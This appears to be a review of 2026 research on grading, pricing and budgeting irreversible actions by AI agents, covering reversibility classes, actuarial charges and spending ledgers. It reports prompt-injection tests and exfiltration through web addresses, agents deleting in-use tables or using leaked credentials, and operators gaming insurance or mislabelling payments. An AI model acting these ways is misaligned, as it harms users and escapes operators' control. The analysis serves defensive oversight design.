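The score combines how much value is lost with how sure the catalogue's author is. A score of 0.81 could mean that the passenger will certainly lose 19% of the value, or that she will lose nothing if the catalogue is right, but its author isn't sure it is. Anyone turning the grade into a charge needs to know which. Using the lowest step's score also hides losses that add up, because a way back with five steps at 0.81 scores the same as one with a single such step.

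The scale is also coarser in practice than it looks. Among 979 approved ways back, Kang and colleagues found only four scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many ways back pass. In a separate set of airline decisions where the program had found at least one possible way back, 36.6% had one that passed at a threshold of 0.80, but only 17.6% did at 0.85.

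Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average score for completing the task correctly, out of 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 with the two stronger ones.

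The results for the shop were mostly worse. The program often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, although customers may have asked for them. With one of the stronger models, the average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. The airline's catalogue contains no exact reversals, since rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number. When Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact reversals, it therefore blocked almost every change. The tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better just by making fewer changes.

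Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over a rule that blocks nearly everything. They also didn't check whether the blocked actions would have done harm, and they didn't test the undo steps by running them.

### What undoing an action would cost

A planner can also calculate the cost of undoing an action, given the cost and all possible outcomes of each available action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, by researchers at JPMorgan, uses the example of a shopping agent for which returning a delivered item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the item may be unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

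Adding an item is easy to undo, with a cost of 1 whether or not the addition worked. The agent gets back to where it started by removing the item if it was added, or by repeating the search if it wasn't.

Placing an order is harder to undo, because the item may ship before the agent can cancel. To get back to having the item in the cart, the agent must cancel or return the order, search for the item and add it again:

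$$\text{not yet shipped: } 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{shipped: } 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.$$

The agent can't control which of these happens, so the paper uses the larger figure. With a budget of 12, the agent has a possible way back whichever one happens. But 12 isn't guaranteed to be enough, because the item may be unavailable when the agent tries to add it again. That could happen any number of times, so the guaranteed cost has no upper limit.

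This may be less serious than it sounds. Suppose each attempt to add the item succeeds half the time. The agent needs two attempts on average, and each costs 2 including the search, so the average cost after shipping is 10 + 4 = 14. The chance that the actual cost exceeds 30 is one in 1,024. The paper doesn't calculate averages because its planning models contain no probabilities. It suggests asking a person before any action whose cost isn't guaranteed to stay within an acceptable limit, which here would mean asking before every order.

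The answer also depends on what counts as undoing the order. If a customer who has changed her mind only wants her money back, and not the item back in her cart, one cancellation or return is enough, and the guaranteed cost is 10.

The researchers applied their method to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. It found a possible way back for 900 of them. For 383 of those 900, it could also guarantee a return at a limited cost. For another 506, all but two of them from a single problem, it could guarantee a return only by assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed, with no limit on the cost. It proved 158 actions irreversible and left the remaining 813 unclassified.

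The method gave no answer for 43% of the actions, even in artificial problems whose rules were completely known. A company could use it for a well-defined process such as orders and refunds, but it would still need another way to grade most of what an agent does.

### Can better planning remove the cost?

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes her request halfway through a task, when something the agent has already done conflicts with the new version. According to their main proposition, if that action is reversible, the only cost is that of undoing it. If it is compensable, there is a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and if it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request.

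The proof mostly restates the definitions of the classes, so the proposition can't help anyone classify a particular action. The proposition is also slightly stronger than the definitions support. They don't require compensation to cost anything, and some shops cancel orders for free. They also count an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be too expensive, even though the new request may still be possible at a high price.

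A weaker version of the claim holds. Once the agent has acted, the available tools determine the easiest way to undo the action, and a better planner can't improve on it. But a better planner may find an easier way than the one its operator had in mind, and it can avoid or delay the action beforehand.

Zhai and colleagues also derive a minimum number of compensable or irreversible actions from the share of available tools in those two categories. This doesn't follow, because agents don't use all their tools equally often. An agent whose tools are half irreversible and half reversible might use the irreversible ones for only 2 of its 100 calls, but the formula would give a minimum of 50.

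Their experiments are better evidence. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, a simulated user changed the request partway through a task such as planning an event. Agents that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79 out of 5 for quality. Agents that went back to just before the first conflicting action scored 3.07, and agents that started over scored 3.17. Starting over threw away 11.4 completed steps on average, compared with 0.8 for going back to just before the first conflicting action.

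Careful recovery saved a lot of work, but neither method matched knowing the request in advance. When every tool was reversible, agents that went back only as far as necessary scored 0.19 below those that knew the request in advance. With other mixtures of tools, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77, which fits the idea that the tools limit recovery. But the gap didn't grow steadily as reversible tools became scarcer. The researchers also simulated the tools and assigned their classes, so the experiments don't test whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

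### How accurate are the classes?

Waghmare and Sufi have tried to classify real tools. They drafted, with help from AI, a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The registry puts 62% of the tools in R0 and more than half of the rest in R4.

The protocol already lets developers label a tool as read-only, as destructive or as affecting the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes and compared the two gradings for 481 tools. The gradings differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 61 of them, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. The labels were stricter than the registry in 41 of these cases and more lenient in 20. Ten tools graded irreversible in the registry had a read-only label.

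Some disagreement was unavoidable because no label covers compensation, so none translates into R2. For the other tools, the comparison doesn't show which grading is right, because the registry is a draft.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and gave ratings for 148. Only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The agreement was very uneven:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
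|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The ratings mostly matched for actions that change nothing and actions that nobody can undo, but rarely for those in between. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a higher class. This disagreement matters most to an operator because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

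The overall match rate of 51% may make the registry look worse than it is, because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the rate to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because no independent reviewer has rated the tools. Sufi helped write the scheme, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal wrongly treated a browser tool as harmless, although the tool could also write a file.

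The classifier also passed all 738 checks of whether it follows its rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks do not test whether the rules are correct.

### Would the classes stop an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their system to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, testers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could identify the action responsible.

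A rule that requires approval whenever an agent changes something would have stopped 18 of the 29 actions for approval, while the R0–R4 system would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the R0–R4 system would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

The whole improvement depends on how the system treats web visits. Opening a web page normally counts as reading, but an agent that has read a private message can leak it by opening a web address that contains the text. The system therefore adds a rule that once an agent has read any data, every call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the operator has approved the destination. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, the system stopped 18 of the 29 actions, the same number as the simple rule.

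All 11 extra cases came from tests in which the agent used a workplace chat program. They are a good reason to track what an agent has read, but they don't show that five classes work better than two. The runs were also recordings, so nobody received the approval requests, and a real user might have approved some of the attacks.

### Does undoing it actually work?

An R1 rating depends on a specific way of restoring the earlier state, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several. In one test, they saved a copy of a text file, edited the file as an agent would, and then undid the edit. Restoring the copy worked if nobody else had changed the file, but if a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, this erased her work every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

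They found similar problems with Git, a program that developers use to record changes to their code. The registry puts saving a change in R1 because a single command can undo it. The command worked in ordinary cases, but if the developer was in the middle of a merge, which combines two versions of a project, it restored the files and lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, a command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and kept the agent's.

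This kind of loss can go unnoticed in a database. Suppose an agent creates a table, a colleague adds a customer to it, and the agent then undoes its action by deleting the table. The customer's record is gone, but the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compares those two states would count this as a perfect recovery.

The registry can also rate a tool's actions as less reversible than they are. It assigns R4 to a tool that changes existing database records, because the change takes effect immediately and the database's own undo command no longer works. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different record. If someone had changed the same record, the restore procedure left the newer value alone.

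A system can also fail to undo actions for which it has a recovery function. In the tests for *Task-State Governance*, an agent that operates ordinary screen interfaces restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents failed in all eight of theirs, but they had no recovery function.

Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in everyday use. They didn't test what happens when two people change something at the same moment, or when the system crashes during recovery. They don't claim that the scheme has reduced harm in any real deployment.

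Their tests do suggest that a grade can expire. An agent may be able to undo an edit perfectly at noon, but if a colleague has built on it by one o'clock, undoing it would destroy her work. An operator who relies on an R1 rating therefore needs to check for later changes before undoing anything.

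## How is a single irreversible action priced before it runs?

An account needs an amount for each action as well as a grade. The most detailed proposal for setting that amount is *Insuring Every Action* (May 2026) by Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. It describes the Actuarial Action Interface (AAI), a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent can only propose actions. For each proposal, the AAI calculates a charge and checks it against the remaining budget, which Chen calls the reserve. It then either carries out the action or replaces it with a safer one.

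### Seven classes and their safe defaults

The AAI first assigns the action to one of seven classes, based on the tool's specification and the details of the call rather than the agent's own description.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looking up an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Adding a row to a table | The action itself |
| Small payment | Store credit below a fixed cap | The action itself |
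| Modifying write | Changing an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Deleting a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | A refund above the cap | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass the request to a person |

The charge is the difference in risk between an action and its safe default. In the first three classes, the default is the action itself, so the charge is zero. In the other four, the default records the agent's intended action without carrying it out. Chen fixes the defaults in advance because an operator who could choose one afterwards could reduce the charge by picking a risky default.

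An action that commits someone outside the company counts as an external commitment even if it also fits another class because, according to Chen, no budget could price reversing an obligation to a third party. The AAI still prices these actions, and in one of Chen's tests it let agents make airline bookings once the budget was large enough.

### Calculating the charge

The formula comes from a companion paper. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the charge for an action *a* with safe default *a*⁰ as

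$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0}).$$

*L* is the total loss by the end of the task, and ρ is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. In both terms, the agent is assumed to follow the same policy afterwards. If the safe default is riskier than the action, the result is negative and the charge is set to zero.

For ρ, Chen mainly uses

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E\left[e^{\gamma L}\right],$$

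where a larger γ gives more weight to large losses.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a table that looks unused. There is a 5% chance that another program still needs it, in which case the loss is 1,000. The expected loss is 50. With γ at 0.002, the charge is

$$500 \times \ln\left(0.95 + 0.05\,e^{2}\right) \approx 139,$$

because the safe default, a note in a log, loses nothing. The charge is nearly three times the expected loss because the rule penalises the small chance of a large loss.

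The AAI then adds a safety margin in case the estimate is too low. If the margin is 61, the quote is 200. An agent with a reserve of 500 could delete the table and would have 300 left. It wouldn't get the 200 back if the deletion turned out to be harmless. An agent with a reserve of 150 couldn't delete the table, so the AAI would log the proposed deletion instead.

If the quote fits the reserve, the AAI issues a token for that one action. Before using the token, it checks that the data behind the quote hasn't changed. If a colleague has edited the table, the AAI has to quote again or use the safe default. This partly deals with the problem of grades that expire.

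The scheme works only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools. Chen says the AAI does not protect against stolen or leaked credentials, such as the one PocketOS's agent found.

For refunds, Chen's tests of possible loopholes use a simpler formula. The first $50 is free, and every further dollar costs 1.5 units, so a refund of $500 costs

$$1.5 \times (500 - 50) = 675.$$

With a reserve of 500, the AAI drafts the refund for a person to approve, but with a reserve of 1,000 it pays the customer, leaving 325 in the reserve. The charge is larger than the refund, which could make sense if one wrongful refund encourages further fraud.

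Under an earlier version of the rules, an agent could avoid the charge for giving away the same $500 by splitting it into ten $50 coupons, each small enough to be free. Chen closed this loophole by applying the formula to the total paid to a customer over a period. Even then, an agent with a reserve of 500 could have issued seven coupons before running out, so the AAI prices the whole set before it allows the first one.

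### Four tests and their units

Chen tested the AAI on simulated refunds, recordings of agents working for a simulated shop and airline, and recordings of agents managing a database. Each test measured the agents' "authority", the share of their priced actions that the AAI allowed, at different budgets. In all but the database test, larger and riskier actions counted for more.

| Test | Cases | Reserve needed to allow half | Reserve needed to allow three-quarters |
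|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 scripted situations | 289 | 651 |
| Shop | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 876 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | Not reached |

(The paper contradicts itself on the database. One passage puts the reserve for half above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but also reports that the AAI allowed 55% at that budget.)

The reserve is measured in units of simulated loss, which the paper often writes as dollars although no real money was lost. Chen's loss model assigned a loss to each mistake, such as 1,350 for deleting a table that was still in use and 700 for deleting the wrong rows.

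Most of the charge for a database action seems to have been the same large addition, probably the safety margin, whatever the action could destroy. In a live trial on the same kind of database, the two GPT models used an average of 6,402 units of reserve when they deleted the table and 5,752 when they deleted the rows. Both amounts are exactly 5,052 more than the assigned loss. The refund formula has no such addition, which may explain the 22-fold range between refunds and databases. Chen instead attributes the range to how irreversible the worst actions are in each setting. In Chen's separate loophole tests, the charge for deleting a table was only 1,000.

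The refund test gives the best evidence that pricing can do better than a simple rule. With no controls, the average loss was 302. A fixed cap on the size of each action allowed 75% of the agents' authority and reduced the loss only to 287, while the AAI with a budget of 700 allowed 77% and reduced it to 147. However, these results come from five situations whose losses Chen chose.

In the database test, the AAI worked more like a switch. It allowed no priced actions at budgets up to 5,250. At 6,500, agents deleted a table in 53% of runs, and the average loss was 947, compared with about 1,075 without any controls. The AAI compares the charge only with the remaining reserve, so the benefit of a deletion has no effect on whether it is approved.

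### The live trial

For the live trial, Chen connected GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a working database and gave them two clean-up tasks, one involving a table that looked unused but wasn't. Each model attempted each task five times at every setting.

With a budget of 500, the AAI prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. The gate worked, but these runs don't show that the charges were right, because every harmful action was charged more than ten times the budget. A rule against changing the database would also have prevented the entire loss.

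With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the table in all five of their runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. After a refusal, the models averaged between 1 and 2.4 further priced proposals. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator can't assume that a model that gives up quickly on one task will do so on another.

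### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Chen's ρ is one of several ways to turn an uncertain loss into a number. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use value-at-risk, the threshold that a loss will stay at or below with a stated probability, such as 95%. They chose it because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, but they acknowledge that the sum of charges based on it can be too low.

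Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing 100. It loses nothing 96% of the time, so its 95% value-at-risk is 0. If an agent takes two independent actions of this kind, the chance that neither causes a loss is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. That is below 95%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100, even though the separate charges for the two actions add up to 0. An agent charged this way could take a hundred of these actions without using any of its budget, although it would lose 400 on average.

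Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one action, those cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing:

$$\frac{0.04 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 0}{0.05} = 80.$$

For the pair, there is a 0.16% chance of losing 200. The other 4.84% of the worst cases lose 100:

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2.$$

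The separate charges add up to 160, which covers the pair. This holds in general, because the expected shortfall of a group is never more than the sum of its members' expected shortfalls.

The drawback is that an operator may set aside far too much. A hundred of these actions would have total charges of 8,000, but their expected shortfall as a group is about 850 if they are independent. The 8,000 would be right if all hundred failed together, as they might if the same malicious message had fooled every agent.

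When decisions come in stages, expected shortfall can also lead a company to reverse its plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the company averages the worst half of cases instead of the worst 5%. There is a 50% chance that a data transfer will fail tomorrow. If it fails, the company can abandon it and lose 90, or retry it with a 50% chance of losing 100. Today, planning to retry means a 25% chance of losing 100, which gives an expected shortfall of 50. Planning to abandon gives 90, so the company plans to retry. But once the transfer has failed, retrying has an expected shortfall of 100 and abandoning still has 90, so the company abandons the transfer.

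Chen prefers this rule because it avoids such reversals, but pricing actions separately under it can charge too little when they share a cause of failure. For independent actions, the separate charges add up exactly to the charge for the group. If two deletions like the one above always fail together, however, their separate charges total 277, while the same formula gives 651 for the pair. To charge the full 651, an operator would have to know that the deletions are connected and price them jointly.

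### Insurance for agents

A charge can limit what an agent does, but it doesn't compensate anyone when something goes wrong. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for compensation. In its example, a customer asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. A third party holds the agent's $2 fee until someone has checked the result. An underwriter, who takes on the risk of a loss, charges the customer $0.20 and requires the company behind the agent to deposit $1. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays the customer up to an agreed limit and may be able to keep the deposit.

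If every failure lost the whole $10 and the underwriter kept the $1, it would break even before expenses at a failure rate of about 2.2%. Hua and colleagues made up these prices to illustrate the procedure. Their standard leaves the risk estimate to the underwriter, so it does not solve the problem of setting the charge.

Insurance can compensate the customer for a loss, but somebody still bears it. Like an assurance bond, it works best when money can make up for the loss.

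*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing each customer's insurance price on records of what agents did and on controls that the insurer can check. It estimates that if everyone paid the same price, customers using agents for documents and web tasks would subsidise those using them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. The safer customers would then leave, and the insurer would have to raise its price for the rest. These figures depend on rules that assign a cost to each kind of failure, not on records of claims paid.

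In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the insurer QBE, propose a blueprint for AI insurance. It would exclude agents that explore without a defined task, improve themselves or set their own goals, because there are no comparable past cases. Some of the least predictable irreversible actions would therefore have no ordinary insurance.

Insurance also gives operators a reason to make their agents look safer than they are. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that a badly formatted tool call never runs, so a naive system would treat it as safe and charge nothing. In one test, about 36% of Kimi-K2.5's calls were invalid. Suppose the average charge is 100, a successful call is worth 60 to the operator, and a failed one costs it 20. The operator then loses 40 on each success but only 20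 on each failure, so it would prefer an unreliable model. A fee of at least 20 for each invalid call removes this advantage. An operator could also insure a reliable model and then run a cheaper one, and Chen proposes penalties to discourage this.

### Does any scheme charge for lost learning?

Residual loss is only one part of what an irreversible action can cost. The other is quasi-option value, or lost learning.

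Suppose an agent can sign a nonrefundable contract today for $1,000. Tomorrow, another supplier will quote either $800 or $1,200 for the same service, with equal probability. If the agent signs today, the company gets what it paid for, so there is no residual loss. But waiting a day would save $200 half the time, or $100 on average. Under Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's rule, the charge for an order of this size would be $520, whether or not a second quote was coming.

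*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about when agents should check stored information, explains why the expected loss of an action can't measure the benefit of learning more before acting. In the earlier example of the old database, the expected damage from deletion is 30. If the accountants check first, that figure has a 70% chance of falling to 0 and a 30% chance of rising to 100. The average is still 30, so checking helps only because the company can then decide not to delete the database.

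None of the 2026 schemes for pricing tool calls has a separate charge for lost learning. Zhai and colleagues count the cost of undoing an action or compensating for it. Chen defines the irreversibility premium by the loss that no later action can remove.

Chen's formula could still capture some of the value of learning, depending on what the agent would do after the safe default. Suppose the formula uses plain averages and the agent would keep the old database for a year, then delete it regardless of what the accountants find. The expected damage is 30 whether the agent deletes it now or later, so the charge for deleting now is zero. If the agent would instead delete it only when the accountants find nothing missing, waiting causes no damage and the charge is 30. But the formula counts only losses, so it would miss the $100 saving on the contract unless the operator counted paying an unnecessarily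 high price as a loss.

Other recent work on AI agents comes closer. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they ignore quasi-option value. That is true of a system that treats each decision as its last, but one that plans for what it may learn already includes this value. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) calculates the gain from choosing after new information arrives instead of before, with the action delayed in both cases, which is the same comparison as quasi-option value. It weighs this gain against the loss from delay to decide when to act, but doesn't enter the gain in an account.

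*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) puts a value on keeping an option open, citing Arrow and Fisher. It considers whether an agent that stores a summary should also keep access to the original source. In its example, an agent without that access has an average loss of 0.25. With access, the total falls to about 0.22, which includes about 0.03 for keeping the access and a further amount for consulting the source, which the agent does only when it needs to. The same reasoning could apply to deleting a file, though the paper deals only with memory.

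An operator who wants to charge for both residual loss and lost learning cannot always add the two. For the old database, each is 30, so the sum is 60. Charging 60 is right if the agent expects to pay the same 30 for residual loss when it deletes the database next year instead. Before any charges, deleting now is worth 52 to this agent and waiting is worth 42. The charges reduce these values to −8 and 12, so the agent waits.

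A more far-sighted agent knows that next year's charge will be zero if the accountants find nothing missing, so it already values waiting at 42. The extra 30 can make it too cautious. In the earlier case where deletion saved 35 this year, deletion was worth 47 after the expected damage and was the right choice. With the full charge of 60, this agent would value deletion at only 17 and would wait.

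## How does a budget for irreversible actions work?

Once an operator has a charge for each action, it has to add up the charges and decide what happens when the total reaches a limit. Chen's reserve does this for one agent at a time. Two other proposals from 2026 also set limits for groups of agents, one for military drones and one for companies.

### A budget for military drones

Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, published the military proposal, *The Controllability Trap*, in March. Each drone adds up its permanence scores and pauses for re-authorisation at a limit. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. A group of *M* drones also has a limit on its combined total, which is the sum of each drone *m*'s own total:

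$$I_C^{\text{swarm}}(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} I_C^{(m)}(t).$$

In Sahoo's worked example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has a limit of 5.0, and the group has a limit of 25. If all eight are equally active, the group reaches its limit when each drone has used about 3.1.

Sahoo divides the work among four institutions. The developer scores the tool calls and builds the accounting into the software. The procurement agency checks that the scores are accurate and that nothing can bypass the limit. The commander sets the limit for each mission and can top it up. A national regulator sets minimum standards for the scoring.

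The scale is the weakest part of the proposal. Ten actions that score 0.1 use as much of the budget as one weapons release, so a limit of 5.0 allows either fifty minor actions or five weapons releases. A commander may accept the fifty minor actions but be horrified by five weapons releases. Sahoo writes in an appendix that the score should also reflect how many people or things an action affects, but this can't raise the score of an action already at the maximum of 1.

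The limit also takes effect one action late. The appendix counts only the tool calls a drone has already made, so a drone at 4.9 can still carry out an action that scores 1 before pausing at 5.9. That action could be the weapons release. If all eight drones act at the same moment, the group could go from 24.9 to 32.9. The drones must show the commander their planned calls and expected scores, so an attentive commander could step in beforehand, but the rule doesn't make a drone wait.

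Another part of the framework would usually stop the drone from taking irreversible actions much earlier. Sahoo scores human control as the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. If the score falls below 0.6, the drones may take only reversible actions. A drone with a limit of 5.0 could therefore take no more irreversible actions once it had used more than 2.0. The commander gets a separate low-budget warning when less than 30% remains, which means the drone has used more than 3.5. A drone that follows the first rule would normally never use that much.

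In the paper's worked example, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, and one drone keeps watching a supposed target after the commander tells it to stop. It moves around and transmits its assessment, which uses 0.85 of the budget of 5.0 in five minutes and cuts the remaining share from 88% to 71%. Seventeen minutes later, the overall score is back at 0.86, so at least 86% of the budget must be available again. Since a total of past actions can't fall by itself, the commander must have reset part of it or raised the limit to more than 10, but neither step appears in the example. The paper reports no trials with real or simulated drones.

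### Checking the account before the action

In September, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler proposed checking the limit before each action and charging for residual loss instead of permanence. In their purchasing example, 32 orders of $15,000 fill the budget. The charge for each order is $7,800, more than twice the average loss of $3,750, or 25% of the order's value.

The ledger has an account for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents working on the same job) and for the whole organisation. When an agent proposes an order, a separate program calculates the charge and checks it against all three accounts. Suppose the order is for $15,000 and the accounts stand as follows.

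| Account | Limit | Charges so far | Total with this order | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12,500 | $0 | $7,800 | Yes |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $140,400 | $148,200 | Yes |
| Company | $250,000 | $244,000 | $251,800 | No |

The program refuses the order and charges nothing to any account. If the company had spent $10,000 less, the program would have reserved $7,800 in all three accounts in a single step. Without the single step, two agents that propose orders at the same time could both find the same $7,800 available and both spend it.

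A reservation becomes a permanent charge when the order goes through. If the supplier rejects the order, the program cancels the reservation and the $7,800 becomes available again. The company can also get the charge back if it later recovers the loss.

Some budgets for agents don't keep a running total. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another with a spending ceiling. The protocol leaves adding up the second agent's spending to whatever software runs the agents, so the protocol itself could allow ten 40-cent purchases under a 50-cent ceiling.

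Even ordinary spending limits are hard to enforce. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which AI agents overran them, and proposes a budget that a program can't copy. When an agent spends part of its balance, a smaller balance replaces the old one, so an agent that gives $10 to another agent can't accidentally spend the same $10. But any part of the program that has permission to create budgets can create a new one.

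### When nobody knows whether an action happened

Sometimes the ledger reserves a charge and the agent sends a payment but gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the reply was lost.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the program can't simply return the charge after a while. Suppose a company allows two payments and gives two agents, A and B, an allowance for one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the program assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance. B then uses that allowance to make another payment, and A's payment goes through late. The company has made three payments on a budget for two, even though it never had more than two allowances out at once.

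Their solution is to keep charging for the payment until someone finds out what happened. At any time, the budget has to satisfy

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{uncertain} + \text{spent} + \text{written off} = \text{issued}.$$

"In transit" means that one agent is passing an allowance to another. After A's reply is lost, one allowance is spent and one is uncertain, so nothing is available for B. The uncertain allowance becomes available again only if the payment service proves that it didn't make A's payment and won't make it later. If nobody can ever find out whether the payment was made, the company writes the allowance off, which may waste some of the budget on payments that never happened.

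A similar problem arises when two data centres lose contact. If $7,800 remains in a shared budget, neither can safely spend it, because the other might be spending it too. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can keep spending during such a break only if the company has already divided the budget between the data centres. But then one data centre may run out while the other has plenty left.

They checked the design using software that tries many possible sequences of events, and they made two real processes crash at awkward moments. The budget held in every case they tested. They also deliberately reintroduced the mistake of returning charges after a timeout, and their checks caught it. These tests cover the account's arithmetic but not whether the charges are right.

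### How much work does the limit refuse?

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the ledger kept the company within its limit by rejecting many orders. This worked with ten to a thousand agents, as long as the charges were correct.

On an ordinary day, the fifty agents proposed a total of about 25 orders. After the price alert, they proposed about 125 more within a twentieth of a day. The ledger allowed all the routine orders before the alert and 14% of the orders in the rush. That left almost no budget, so the ledger also refused routine orders until the budget refilled. A hospital that uses such a system to buy supplies could be unable to order bandages because its agents had used up the budget that morning stocking up on something else.

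The ledger also blocks orders long before the company can expect to lose $250,000. The 32 orders in the example are worth $480,000 together, and the company loses 25% of that on average, or $120,000. If losses on different orders are independent, good outcomes will mostly offset a few bad ones, and the company could place about 59 orders and still be 95% sure of losing less than $250,000. The ledger allows only 32 because it adds up a bad outcome for every order, as if they would all go badly together.

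A larger budget recovers some of this work. In the simulation, the company could raise the budget to $375,000 before the risk of losing more than $250,000 began to grow. With a $500,000 budget, it lost more than $250,000 in a third of the runs.

Pricing by residual loss also helps. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared their ledger with a cap on the face value of all transactions, using a mixture of refundable and final payments. The ledger let through 1.8 times as much value because it didn't charge refundable bookings as if the money could not be recovered. It let through 1.7 times as much as the strongest of the simpler caps, but this fell to 1.2 times as the kinds of payment became more alike. A company with similar transactions could use an ordinary spending cap and let through almost as much value.

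Another test stopped all the agents once actual losses reached the limit. When information about losses was instant, they ended at 1.03 times the limit. When it arrived 50 steps late, a delay as long as the whole rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Stopping agents in response to observed losses can't reverse the irreversible losses that have already happened.

These figures don't show whether the ledger refused the right orders. It serves agents in the order they ask, so a pointless purchase at nine o'clock can use up the allowance needed for an essential one at noon. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest giving low-value purchases less priority as the budget runs down, but someone would have to tell the system which purchases are low-value.

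### What happens when the charges are wrong?

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. Whether the losses do as well depends on the charges.

If every charge is half what it should be, a $15,000 order costs $3,900 and the budget allows 64 of them. The average loss on 64 orders is $240,000, just below the limit, so a little bad luck is enough to exceed it. In the simulation, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the charges were halved. Doubling the budget gave almost the same result, because both changes let through the same orders. But unlike a manager who doubles the budget, one whose charges are too low doesn't know that she has taken more risk.

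Charges that are too high are easier to notice than charges that are too low. With charges four times too high, the ledger let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed, and purchasing staff would complain about that the same day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side. This is sensible if someone is responsible for lowering the charges later, since a company that keeps hearing complaints may switch the system off instead.

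An agent can also set a charge too low, either by mistake or because an attacker controls the agent. Splitting a large payment into small ones defeats a limit on each payment, but doesn't help much against the ledger, because the charge is a fixed percentage of the value. When agents in the simulation split a transfer of $1.5 million, the gates let all of it through and the ledger let through $459,000. Limiting each agent to $12,500 in charges cut the amount the ledger let through to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

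Mislabelling works better for an attacker, because the ledger applies a low charge to a payment labelled refundable. When the simulated agents labelled final transfers as refundable, the ledger let through $1 million and the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. The ledger should therefore determine the payment type itself, from the tool and service the agent uses, and charge the highest rate when the type is unclear. This doesn't help if the official labels are wrong, as some in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry may be.

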